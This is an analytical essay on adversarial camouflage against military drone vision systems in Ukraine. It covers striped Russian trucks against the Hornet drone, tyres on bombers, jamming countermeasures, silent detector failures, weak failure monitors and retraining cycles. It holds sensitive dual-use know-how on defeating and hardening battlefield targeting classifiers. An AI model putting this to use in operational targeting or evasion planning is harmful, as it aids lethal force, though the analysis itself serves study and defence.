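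In the adaptive attacks, the deceiver also had full access to the retrained detector. In war, he would need a captured copy or a good substitute. Without either, he would have only his old pattern, which did far less damage in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A substitute may not be good enough once the defender has trained against such patterns. Fang and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between ordinary detectors, but Li and colleagues report that two kinds of patch designed to transfer between models had almost no effect on a detector trained with PBCAT.

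## How fast have deceptions and remedies followed each other in Ukraine?

At the end of May 2026, photographs began to circulate showing Russian army trucks painted with bold black and white stripes, apparently to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian attack drones. The photographs date the start of this countermeasure cycle to within a few days, but the later steps are much harder to date. No public figures have been found so far for how well the stripes worked or how soon Ukraine countered them. The contest over radio control is better documented. Russia, and then Ukraine, used optical fibre as a fairly simple way to avoid jamming, while software that can finish an attack without a radio link took two to three years to reach the front in large numbers.

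### The Hornet and the striped trucks

The stripes seem to have been a response to the Hornet, a small propeller-driven aircraft made by the American company Perennial Autonomy that dives into its target and explodes. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) describes the drone largely from Russian studies of wreckage. It weighs about 15 kilograms, carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms, and usually follows roads at 200 metres or lower. Its software searches the camera picture for vehicles and shows the operator a suggested type for each one. The operator picks a target, and from 300 to 500 metres away the drone can complete the attack by itself, even if jamming has cut its link to the operator.

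The broadcaster RFE/RL says Ukraine has used the Hornet since the spring of 2026, while Shumlianskyi says since the spring of 2025. RFE/RL's date probably marks the start of heavy use, and Shumlianskyi's the start of any use. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reprinted France 24 article, mentions a supply deal in July 2025 and cites President Zelensky as saying that Ukraine quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 kilometres between February and April 2026. A few Hornets in 2025 would have given the Russians little reason to repaint their trucks, just as the Germans had little to notice while few aircraft carried the 1.5-metre radar. The Russians took about a year to respond with paint counting from first use, but at most about four months counting from the surge in strikes.

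One of the first photographs, shared by a Telegram channel on 31 May, shows a KamAZ, a heavy Russian lorry, painted in zebra stripes. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), a Russian report from the same day, says the paint covered almost the entire vehicle, including the wheels, and was a precaution against the Hornet drone's cameras. It adds that nobody had yet reported how effective the stripes were.

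A second pattern appeared within days of the first. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026), published on 1 June, shows zebra stripes and a swirling, leaf-like design on two makes of truck. RFE/RL suggests that the swirls may be a sign of the patterns evolving, but they appeared too soon to be a response to a retrained classifier. Different units may simply have painted their trucks differently.

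The Russians probably did not design either pattern against the Hornet's own software. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, they had captured and dismantled a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work. The stripes also look more like ordinary but unfamiliar paint than an adversarial pattern.

### How long could one pattern last?

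Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes a truck "out of distribution". He expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Engineers would retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint, and the cycle would begin again.

The time needed to collect thousands of pictures depends on how many trucks have stripes. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source for that total, which covers the three months to early September and works out at about 110 a day. If one flight in 20 filmed a striped truck, the drones would film five or six such trucks a day, and collecting 2,000 pictures at one per truck would take about a year. At 20 usable frames per truck, it would take less than three weeks, though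 20 frames of one truck are less useful for training a classifier than pictures of 20 trucks. Ukrainian engineers could also use editing software to add stripes to old photographs, as the Dutch researchers did with nets and foliage, instead of waiting for drone footage.

The Economist argued in July, according to UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру"*, that once striped trucks become common, they will turn up in the training data and models will learn to recognise them. An army that paints more trucks therefore protects more of them at first, but also gives the enemy more examples to train on.

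Whether new paint restarts the cycle, as in Humphreys's last step, depends on what the retrained classifier has learned. A swirling pattern may make little difference if the classifier has learned to ignore the paint, but it could work as well as the stripes did at first if the classifier has mostly learned to associate zebra stripes with trucks. Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to cope with an unlimited supply of patterns, and the laboratory results on unfamiliar patterns don't settle the question either.

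A classifier that relies too heavily on the stripes would also make dangerous mistakes. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warns in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that it might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, gave RFE/RL a similar example of software trained on military buses that begins to recognise school buses. To avoid such errors, engineers have to test the new version on civilian traffic as well as striped trucks, which takes more time and pictures.

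The stripes could also put the trucks at greater risk. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so engineers could train a drone to look for the pattern and treat every match as Russian. A striped truck would then be easier to find than a green one, and E(t), the share of the original effect that remains, would fall below zero. It would stay there until the Russians noticed and repainted the trucks.

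### People, heat and the missing alert

Critics of the stripes mostly argue that they would not fool a person. The Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, says the paint would have little effect on an operator who already had a striped truck in his sights. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

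Both statements may be true, and the stripes could still be useful. Authorisation can stop a drone from attacking the wrong vehicle, but if the software fails to mark a truck, nobody will propose attacking it. Newdick likewise thinks the stripes would matter mainly while drones are searching, before an operator has a target to judge.

The effect therefore depends on how closely a person watches the video. As an invented example, suppose the software fails to mark 10% of green trucks and 60% of striped ones. If an operator watches one drone's video and overlooks 20% of the unmarked trucks, the paint raises the share missed by both the software and the operator from 2% to 12%. If he supervises several drones and overlooks 70% of the unmarked trucks, the paint raises that share from 7% to 42%. The example ignores how conspicuous stripes are to anyone who looks, but it shows why they could become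 more useful as one operator takes charge of more drones, which RFE/RL says the Hornet may make possible.

It is unclear how much of the searching people still do. Rozouvan's source says that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting, but not how often the software found the vehicle first. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, Ukraine's defence ministry describes operators flying midrange drones to a chosen area, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's group at the Radionavigation Laboratory, says that remote operators still fly battlefield drones but that AI will soon do more of the work.

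Marijan also objects that a thermal camera detects heat from the engine and bodies, regardless of the paint. This is a good argument against striping a truck to hide it from a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. The argument is weaker for the Hornet, because Shumlianskyi describes two daytime cameras and mentions a thermal one only as an experiment that Russian sources began to report in early spring 2026. Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, told France 24 that the result would depend on how a drone combines the two kinds of camera and whether the paint itself reduces the heat a truck gives off.

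The ministry also says that its software tells real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Paint changes only the texture, so a system that combined all three well should be fairly hard to fool with stripes. The ministry gives no test results, and a Hornet with only daytime cameras could not use heat.

Some Ukrainian specialists dismissed the idea. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* summarises their argument that the "dazzle" paint of the First World War confused optical rangefinders aimed at large, distant ships, and that image-recognition software works on different principles. That is a good reason not to expect the old effect, in which a submarine's crew misjudged a ship's course and speed. But it does not address De Cubber's reason for expecting the paint to work, which is that the training pictures contain nothing like it. One of the Russian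 bloggers who publicised the stripes also doubted that they would affect modern software, and said only combat experience would settle the question.

### After June

Ukraine has said little about its response. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but he declined to discuss specifics. In July, according to UNIAN, a spokesman told The Economist that the Russians were adapting but that Ukraine was adapting faster. Neither statement establishes whether Ukraine retrained a classifier or whether the stripes had caused it much trouble in the first place.

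Brave1 would have good reason to keep quiet about a successful remedy. If the Russians did not know about it, they might keep driving vehicles painted in a pattern that no longer worked instead of repainting them. American radar operators left their sets running through jamming for a similar reason. The lack of a Ukrainian announcement is therefore almost no evidence of when, or whether, the stripes stopped working.

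In TSN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір*, Petro Andriushchenko, an adviser to the mayor of occupied Mariupol, reports that the Russians changed colour again in late summer, painting military trucks orange instead of blue. He suggested that the reason was the approach of autumn, a shortage of blue paint or an attempt to confuse AI. Nobody has confirmed the last explanation, so the change may have had nothing to do with drones and cannot count as a third round of the contest.

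The Russians also changed how they moved supplies. Mail.ru's *ВСУ начали маскировать дроны под птиц* quotes a soldier in a Russian drone regiment, who told the state agency TASS that trucks now stopped about 40 kilometres short of the front and that buggies and small vans covered the next 20 kilometres. His account needs some caution, because he also described Hornets that flap their wings like birds, which matches no other account of the aircraft. If he is right about the trucks, the Russians were not relying on paint to protect them on the most dangerous stretch.

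By autumn the Hornet seemed less formidable. In UNIAN's *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet, що влаштували "логістичний локдаун"*, a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Alex says that enthusiasm for it faded after peaking over the summer, partly because the Russians were gradually learning to counter it. In May, Russian assessments had described the Hornet as extremely hard to shoot down with small arms. But in AiF's *Минобороны РФ*, a defence ministry account from late November, a Russian gunner names jamming and small arms as countermeasures and says that a shotgun is sometimes the most effective weapon. Neither man mentions paint, which suggests that it was not the main Russian remedy. This doesn't prove that the stripes failed, since a soldier who thought they worked might not advertise it.

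Even a clear fall in Hornet strikes between June and November would be hard to attribute to Russian camouflage or any other Russian action, because an American satellite company's restrictions could also have caused it. Ukraine's midrange drones depend heavily on Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite network. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a reprint from The Wall Street Journal, reports that units ran into a speed limit of 100 miles an hour in October and again from 10 November. The Hornet cruises at 60 to 75 miles an hour, so the limit should affect it mainly in its final dive. But pilots quoted in UA.News' *Starshield's speed restrictions are hampering the operations of Ukrainian drones* say that connections sometimes fail at low speeds too, and that they now often need more drones to hit one target.

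A better test would compare striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks, and it would need a large sample. Vesti.bg reports that Tochnyi, a group that verifies footage, located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. If one truck in 20 had been striped and the paint had no effect, six or seven of those strikes would have hit striped trucks on average, but chance alone would reduce the number to three or fewer about one time in ten. Published footage is also a biased sample, because it leaves out drones that passed a striped truck without recognising it, and because units have more reason to post a strike on a striped truck than on a plain one.

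### Tyres on the bombers

An earlier Russian deception is hardly better documented. Around August 2023, car tyres began to appear on the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at their bases. Newdick reproduces a satellite picture, taken on 28 August, of a Tu-95 bomber at the Engels air base with tyres along its wings and on top of its fuselage. His publication, The War Zone, suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare their camera's view with a stored picture.

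About 13 months later, in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said publicly that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on top of its wings. This delay doesn't show how long it took people to notice the trick, because the tyres were visible from space and The War Zone had worked out their probable purpose much earlier.

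Moore was describing computer vision models in general. Her remark makes it plausible that the tyres worked, but it does not show that any Ukrainian missile missed a bomber because of them. There is also no good public date for when the trick stopped working. It may have worked only briefly, because a single clear satellite image of an aircraft with tyres on it might provide the new reference picture that a picture-matching weapon needs. The Russians could respond by rearranging the tyres, which takes less time than repainting a truck, but ground crews would have to clear them off before every flight.

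The Russians also tried other disguises at their bases. According to Newdick, they added shading to warships in Crimea to break up their outlines, and RFE/RL reports that they painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on concrete in the hope of attracting missiles. Moore's larger worry, in Newdick's paraphrase, was that programmers could spend enormous amounts of time improving computer vision and gain very little once a new pattern appeared.

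### The contest over radio control

Pilots still control most short-range drones in Ukraine by radio. They send commands over one link and receive video over another, so jamming either can make the drone miss. Drone builders have responded by moving to other frequencies, replacing the radio with a cable, and letting software take over near the target.

The Hornet shows how far the first method can go. Shumlianskyi writes that its video link uses unusual frequencies, between 1,800 and 3,800 MHz, which most Russian drone detectors do not cover. Its control signals use bands that the Russian army's own radios often use, so they are hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic, as the SN-2 radar's signals were. Even after the Russians recognise the control signals, they may not want to jam them, because a jammer powerful enough to do so may also block the radios of nearby Russian units. The Russians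 had worked out the Hornet's frequencies by May 2026, but detectors built for other bands still need new hardware to pick them up.

A fibre-optic drone has no radio link to jam, because commands and video pass along a thin glass thread that it unwinds behind it. Armies had guided missiles by wire for decades, and the drones were simple enough to build in quantity. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) says the Russians began to cause serious difficulties with these drones in mid-2024. A year later, Ukraine was still racing to catch up with Russian production.

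Letting software finish the attack was much harder. Ukrainian developers began working on it in mid-2023 because jamming kept cutting the link before drones reached their targets. In the second half of that year, the Russians added automatic target tracking to a version of their Lancet attack drone. A video from January 2024 showed one lock on to an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such systems for almost two years still called them "raw". He said the cameras on small drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away.

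The technology became common only after that. Trench Art (2026), a newsletter on the war, reports that the technology was first used on a large scale in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on midrange ones, and that it was just beginning to shape the battlefield in May 2026. The Institute for the Study of War found no large-scale use by either side in early June 2025, so large-scale use on short-range drones probably began in the second half of that year.

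| Development | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian onboard guidance, first demonstration | Work begins, mid-2023 | March 2024 | ~9 months |
| Ukrainian onboard guidance, short-range drones | Work begins, mid-2023 | Large-scale use, ~late 2025 | 2 years or more |
| Ukrainian onboard guidance, midrange drones | Work begins, mid-2023 | Large-scale use, ~spring 2026 | Just under 3 years |
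| Tyuvik, a Russian drone with target tracking | First shown, June 2024 | Serial production, May 2025 | ~11 months |
| Fibre-optic drones | Russian use, mid-2024 | Ukraine still catching up, June 2025 | At least a year |
| Hornet | Heavy use, spring 2026 | Russians partly able to counter it, autumn 2026 | ~6 months |

The rows measure different kinds of interval. The first four show how long it took to develop or produce something, and only the last comes close to measuring how long a weapon stayed useful. Its end date rests on one officer's impression, and satellite trouble may have contributed to it. Drone builders were also changing frequencies and switching to fibre during the two or three years covered by the second and third rows, so those long intervals do not mean that jamming worked unopposed.

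Onboard guidance was first demonstrated after about nine months and took at least another year to spread to short-range drones. Much of that time went into making a working idea reliable and cheap enough for disposable aircraft. Carpet spread about as slowly, but mainly because of supply problems.

Alex wrote that in this war "all trends" change every few months, while Clark and colleagues estimated that equipment and tactics change over weeks. Both may be right about different things, since a unit can change a frequency or a flight path faster than the whole army loses interest in a type of drone. Some changes to the radio link are slow even for a single unit. When Ukrainian pilots looked for alternatives to Starshield in the autumn of 2026, they often had to send drones back to the factory because the makers had set them up to use only that network.

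## Which features of machine perception shorten a deception's life, and which lengthen it?

Software makes a remedy easier to spread and keep, but it can also make a deception harder to notice. Engineers can search a classifier's recorded failures and copy one corrected version to every machine. But when a classifier misses a truck, the miss triggers no alarm or immediate retraining, and every machine running the same version makes the same mistake.

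### Recording a failure and copying the remedy

Most people who expect deceptions to be short-lived also want armed forces to update software faster. West and colleagues recommend aiming for a system that can retrain, check and install a model within 24 to 72 hours. Clark and colleagues' goal is to have secure channels that deliver tested updates to the front in hours.

Recording helps engineers counter a deception because, once they know about striped trucks, they can search weeks of old video for others that the classifier missed. A wartime radar screen usually left no record except the operator's memory.

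Copying helps even more, because an update gives every drone the same ability. A German operator who had learned to pick out steady echoes through chaff, by contrast, could pass on the skill only by teaching it. Labelled pictures also stay in a training set until somebody removes them, whereas American airmen who had seen chaff disrupt the flak took that experience home when their tours ended.

West and colleagues describe a case from mid-2022 in which new Russian camouflage and decoys confused the recognition software on Ukrainian drones. Soldiers worked with volunteer engineers, who retrained the model on new pictures and sent out a patch within days. West and colleagues report no detection rates or dates for the separate steps, so the case is weak evidence of how fast the remedy worked. They also warn that such improvised patches can leave drones in the same army running different versions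 that nobody has properly checked.

The data a machine records is not always available for retraining. An attack drone destroys itself, so its pictures survive only if it transmitted them first, and jamming may have prevented that. West and colleagues report that most data from such systems in the Australian forces is neither in an accessible format nor connected to any central system for retraining.

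### Failures that leave no trace

A radar operator could hardly overlook chaff, but a detector that misses a truck gives the same output as it would for an empty road. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls this a silent failure, in which the detector confidently returns an empty result although an object is present.

Tricks that hide real targets should last longer than tricks that create false ones, because a missed target produces no output for anyone to check. If a detector takes a decoy for a missile launcher, an army may attack it and later find pieces of plywood. If it labels a truck as a bus, it still draws a box that somebody can question. If it misses the truck entirely, the truck is still in the picture, but nobody has a reason to look at that picture rather than thousands of others.

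Human observers can also fail without realizing it. The British did not notice the SN-2 radar for most of a year, even though they were listening for German signals the whole time. Crews watching a screen had the greatest advantage against conspicuous deceptions such as chaff and jamming.

Humphreys's prediction that any one paint job will soon stop working therefore depends on someone first discovering that the classifier misses striped trucks.

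### Ways of noticing

The simplest method is for people to review video that the software has already searched. Suppose one minute in 20 shows a truck, and one truck in 20 has stripes and was missed by the software. A reviewer then has to watch an average of 400 minutes of video, nearly seven hours, to find each missed striped truck. One miss proves little, because classifiers also miss ordinary trucks. If analysts want ten examples before they conclude that the paint is causing the misses, one reviewer needs about 67 hours, or eight or nine working days, while ten reviewers could finish in a day.

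Reviewers also overlook things. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that even the reference labels researchers use to score detectors on standard image collections leave out clearly visible objects.

Strike assessment, the examination of what an attack hit, tends to expose decoys but can't directly reveal a truck that nobody attacked. A fall in the total number of trucks found might still reveal the trick. Suppose drones normally find 40 trucks a day, and chance moves the count by about six (the square root of 40). If stripes hide one truck in 20, the count drops by only two a day. The cumulative shortfall grows in proportion to the number of days, while the cumulative random variation grows with the square root of that number, so the shortfall takes 40 days to reach twice the variation. If stripes hide half the trucks, the shortfall exceeds twice the variation on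 the first day. Weather and changes in traffic would make detection take longer in both cases. A deceiver who uses a trick sparingly can therefore expect a much longer noticing lag.

A second sensor can check a detector automatically. If a thermal camera picks up a truck and the daytime camera's software does not, the drone can save the picture for an engineer. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, list such disagreements among the established ways of finding a detector's mistakes. The method fails if the deception fools both sensors, as multi-spectral camouflage is meant to do. A second sensor can also help an operator find the target without exposing the deception. Defence Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, points out that an operator using a thermal camera might not notice the stripes painted on a truck. He could still attack the truck, but he would have nothing to report about the paint.

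Out-of-distribution alarms are meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs without a second sensor, but many of those used with detectors score only the boxes that the detector has drawn. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the standard test for these alarms, which uses pictures of objects the detector never learned. An ordinary detector drew no box at all in 27% to 59% of the pictures, depending on its training and the collection. These figures do not show how often a detector would miss a repainted truck, because software that looks for vehicles is right to ignore a camel. But if a detector did miss the truck, an alarm of this kind would give no warning. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) has a similar weakness. It uses a second image model to confirm each object that the detector reports, so it can reject a false box but cannot supply a missing one.

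Alarms that examine the whole picture avoid this gap. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether three standard alarms of this kind could pick out the pictures in which a detector had missed a person. On a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, the alarms scored 52.5 to 54.3 on everyday photographs. Many people are hard to detect because they are small or partly hidden, which doesn't make a picture unfamiliar. On cartoons, sketches, bad-weather scenes and other unusual pictures, which are more relevant to deception, the same alarms scored between 52 and 69, which is still poor.

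Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a monitor on labelled examples of the detector's misses. It compares the detector's internal activity with a separate model's representation of the same picture, and raises an alarm when the two diverge. They set it to give a false alarm on 5% of the everyday photographs in which the detector had missed nobody, then left that setting unchanged. The table shows the share of people the detector found before and after the monitor removed the pictures it flagged.

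| Pictures | All pictures | Pictures the monitor accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Average of six unusual kinds, including bad weather | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The monitor cut the proportion of people missed by 57% on everyday photographs but by only about 7% on unusual ones. The paper's conclusion gives roughly 85% for both, which contradicts its own results. A different setting might work better on unusual photographs, since the monitor still scored 80.3 on them on the 50-to-100 scale. But to find that setting, an army would need labelled examples of a trick it had not yet noticed. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test patterns designed to fool both models.

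Keser and Knoll report better results for a monitor in driving scenes. The monitor failed to flag 3% to 21% of the frames in which a detector had missed a vehicle or a person. But where it failed to flag only 3%, its other scores imply that about three in ten of its alarms were false. They trained and tested it on the same kinds of street, so the results give little evidence of how it would handle new deceptions.

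Even an imperfect alarm can speed up human review. Suppose drones take 10,000 pictures a day, of which 20 contain a striped truck that the software missed. An alarm that catches 12 of them and has a 5% false-alarm rate also flags about 500 harmless pictures. A reviewer then finds one real miss in every 43 alarms, compared with one in every 500 pictures without the alarm.

The deceiver's choice of colour may affect how well an alarm for unfamiliar inputs works. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. Most did worse when an unfamiliar mark differed in colour from what the classifier was trained to recognise. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, one method scored 31.5% higher on red ink than on black ink. The study did not test vehicles, but if vehicle detectors behave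 similarly, an alarm might miss black and white stripes more often than an unfamiliar pattern in military green.

### Identical machines

In CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that differences between people protect an army from mass failure. One soldier may make a terrible mistake, but thousands are very unlikely to make the same one, whereas machines running the same software may all make it. Scharre was concerned about weapons that attack the wrong targets, but his reasoning also applies to weapons that fail to attack the intended ones.

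A deception can be harder to notice when there is less variety among those it targets. On the first night over Hamburg, a few German radar operators found bombers through the chaff, so others could have learned from them. If every drone has the same classifier, the deception may fool them all, leaving no successful drone to learn from.

Statisticians can express the loss as the number of independent observers that a group is worth. If n observers make errors with correlation ρ (0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones), then

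effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same language model answering forecasting questions. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between drones could be higher, because identical classifiers give identical answers to the same picture, or lower, because drones see a truck from different angles and in different light.

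An army could run several different classifiers on the same picture and treat any disagreement as a possible clue to a deception. If three classifiers each have a 60% chance of missing a striped truck, and their errors are independent, the chance that they disagree is 1 − 0.6³ − 0.4³, or 72%, whereas three identical classifiers would always agree.

Real classifiers are unlikely to be that independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers took a majority vote among programs written by five different AI models. The vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. These experiments used language models, but vehicle repainting designed to fool one vision model has also worked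 on others. Shared training data may be part of the reason, according to earlier work summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026). If so, Ukraine's many small models may share more gaps than their number suggests, because developers can draw on the same standard dataset.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people exaggerate the harm of relying on one algorithm. They discuss civilian decisions such as hiring and lending, but part of their argument also applies to target classifiers. If ten drones watch ten separate roads and each misses 60% of striped trucks, they miss the same number on average whether their classifiers are identical or different. Using different classifiers helps only when several machines see the same truck or somebody compares their results. If the classifiers are identical, engineers also need to test only one update.

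### How much delay cancels the advantage?

How long a deception stays useful depends heavily on when the other side notices it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that radar crews notice a trick on day 1 and its effect then falls evenly to zero over 60 days as the skill of countering it spreads. Its useful life is equivalent to 31 days at full strength, one before the decline and 30 during it.

Now suppose the same trick fools a classifier completely until an update reaches every machine, 10 days after people notice the problem. If they take N days to notice, the trick's useful life is N + 10 full-effect days. The two lives are equal when N is 21, so the trick lasts longer against the classifier only if people take more than 21 days to notice.

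The break-even point changes with the update time and with the share of machines that the update reaches. In the table, machines that miss the first update have to wait another 30 days. If a share s gets the first update after U days, the useful life is

N + U + 30(1 − s)

| Time from noticing to update | All machines reached | 80% reached | 50% reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 28 days | 22 days | 13 days |
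| 10 days | 21 days | 15 days | 6 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | never | never |

Each entry is the longest people can take to notice the trick if the classifier is to do at least as well as the crews. If an update takes 10 days and reaches only half the machines, people have to notice within six days. "Never" means that the trick lasts longer against the classifier than against the crews even if people notice immediately. Cutting the update time from 10 days to 3 saves a week, which is far less than an army loses by taking two months to notice.

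The comparison assumes that both remedies work perfectly, but German gunners never fully overcame chaff, and retraining recovered only part of the lost performance in most of the experiments on visual deception. If both remedies permanently leave a quarter of the effect in place, the break-even point stays at 21 days, because the same share of the effect remains on both sides. If only retraining leaves a quarter in place, the classifier does worse over the first 100 days even if the deception is noticed instantly, with the equivalent of 32.5 days at full effect against 31 for the other side.

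Crews could also begin to adapt during the raid itself, an advantage that no quick update can match. West and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a machine to adapt during contact with the enemy with current technology, and recommend changing it between engagements instead.

### A person beside the machine

In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Humphreys says a person can easily see through the stripes. An operator watching the video could therefore cut the noticing lag to a few days, but only if he reports what he sees. If he spots a truck that the software missed, his natural response is to attack it and move on. The strike then looks like a success, and the engineers may never hear that the classifier failed. West and colleagues accordingly want units to train operators to recognise when a system needs changing.

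Suppose five striped trucks a day appear in the video, and analysts need five reports before they see a pattern. An operator with one drone spots 80% of the trucks and reports half of those, or two a day, so the analysts have their evidence in two and a half days. An operator supervising several drones spots 30% and has time to report only a tenth of those, so the analysts wait about 33 days. With a 10-day update, the first noticing lag is well within the 21-day limit and the second is well outside it, although both teams have a person checking the machine.

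Trust can have the same effect as workload. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on autonomous weapons, argues that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, leads supervisors to approve decisions without scrutiny when they have little time. ARI wants US law to require a five-second window for a human decision before most autonomous attacks. This might prevent some attacks on the wrong target, but it would not help with a silent failure, because when the machine misses a truck, the operator has nothing to approve or reject.

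ARI reasons mostly from how people and machines generally behave, but CNAS describes an actual case. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The software had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes on radars. The Patriot needed human approval to fire, and the operator accepted the identification. A separate system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves should also have prevented the attack, but it performed very poorly. A Pentagon task force later wrote that many training exercises had already revealed this weakness, and it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. People had noticed the failure long before the war, so noticing a problem quickly does not guarantee that it will be fixed soon.

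### What an update can undo

A classifier uses the same set of internal values to recognise everything. Retraining it on striped trucks changes those values and can make it worse at recognising other things. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. A radar operator who learned to read through chaff could presumably still read a clear screen.

The Dutch experiment with edited photographs contains a milder example. The edits that helped most with foliage and netting made the detector worse on multi-spectral camouflage, even though most of the training pictures were the old ones. Engineers therefore have to test for such losses.

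A small drop in accuracy on common targets can outweigh a large improvement on rare ones. Suppose an update raises the share of striped trucks that the classifier finds from 40% to 90%, but lowers the share of ordinary trucks from 90% to 87%. If 50 of every 1,000 trucks have stripes, the army finds 25 more striped trucks and 28 or 29 fewer ordinary ones. A test on striped trucks alone would show a large improvement and miss the overall loss.

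Forgetting also means that an old trick can work again, as Bayer and colleagues found when they retrained a detector only on new adversarial patches. An army might lose old examples unintentionally, because a new supplier may start from different data or engineers may trim the training set so that a small model retrains quickly. Engineers could guard against this by keeping every old trick in the test set, even after dropping it from training. Testing needs far fewer pictures than training, and it would show before release whether an old pattern worked again. Without such a test, the army would learn of the problem only when somebody noticed it, while the enemy could check by repainting a few trucks.
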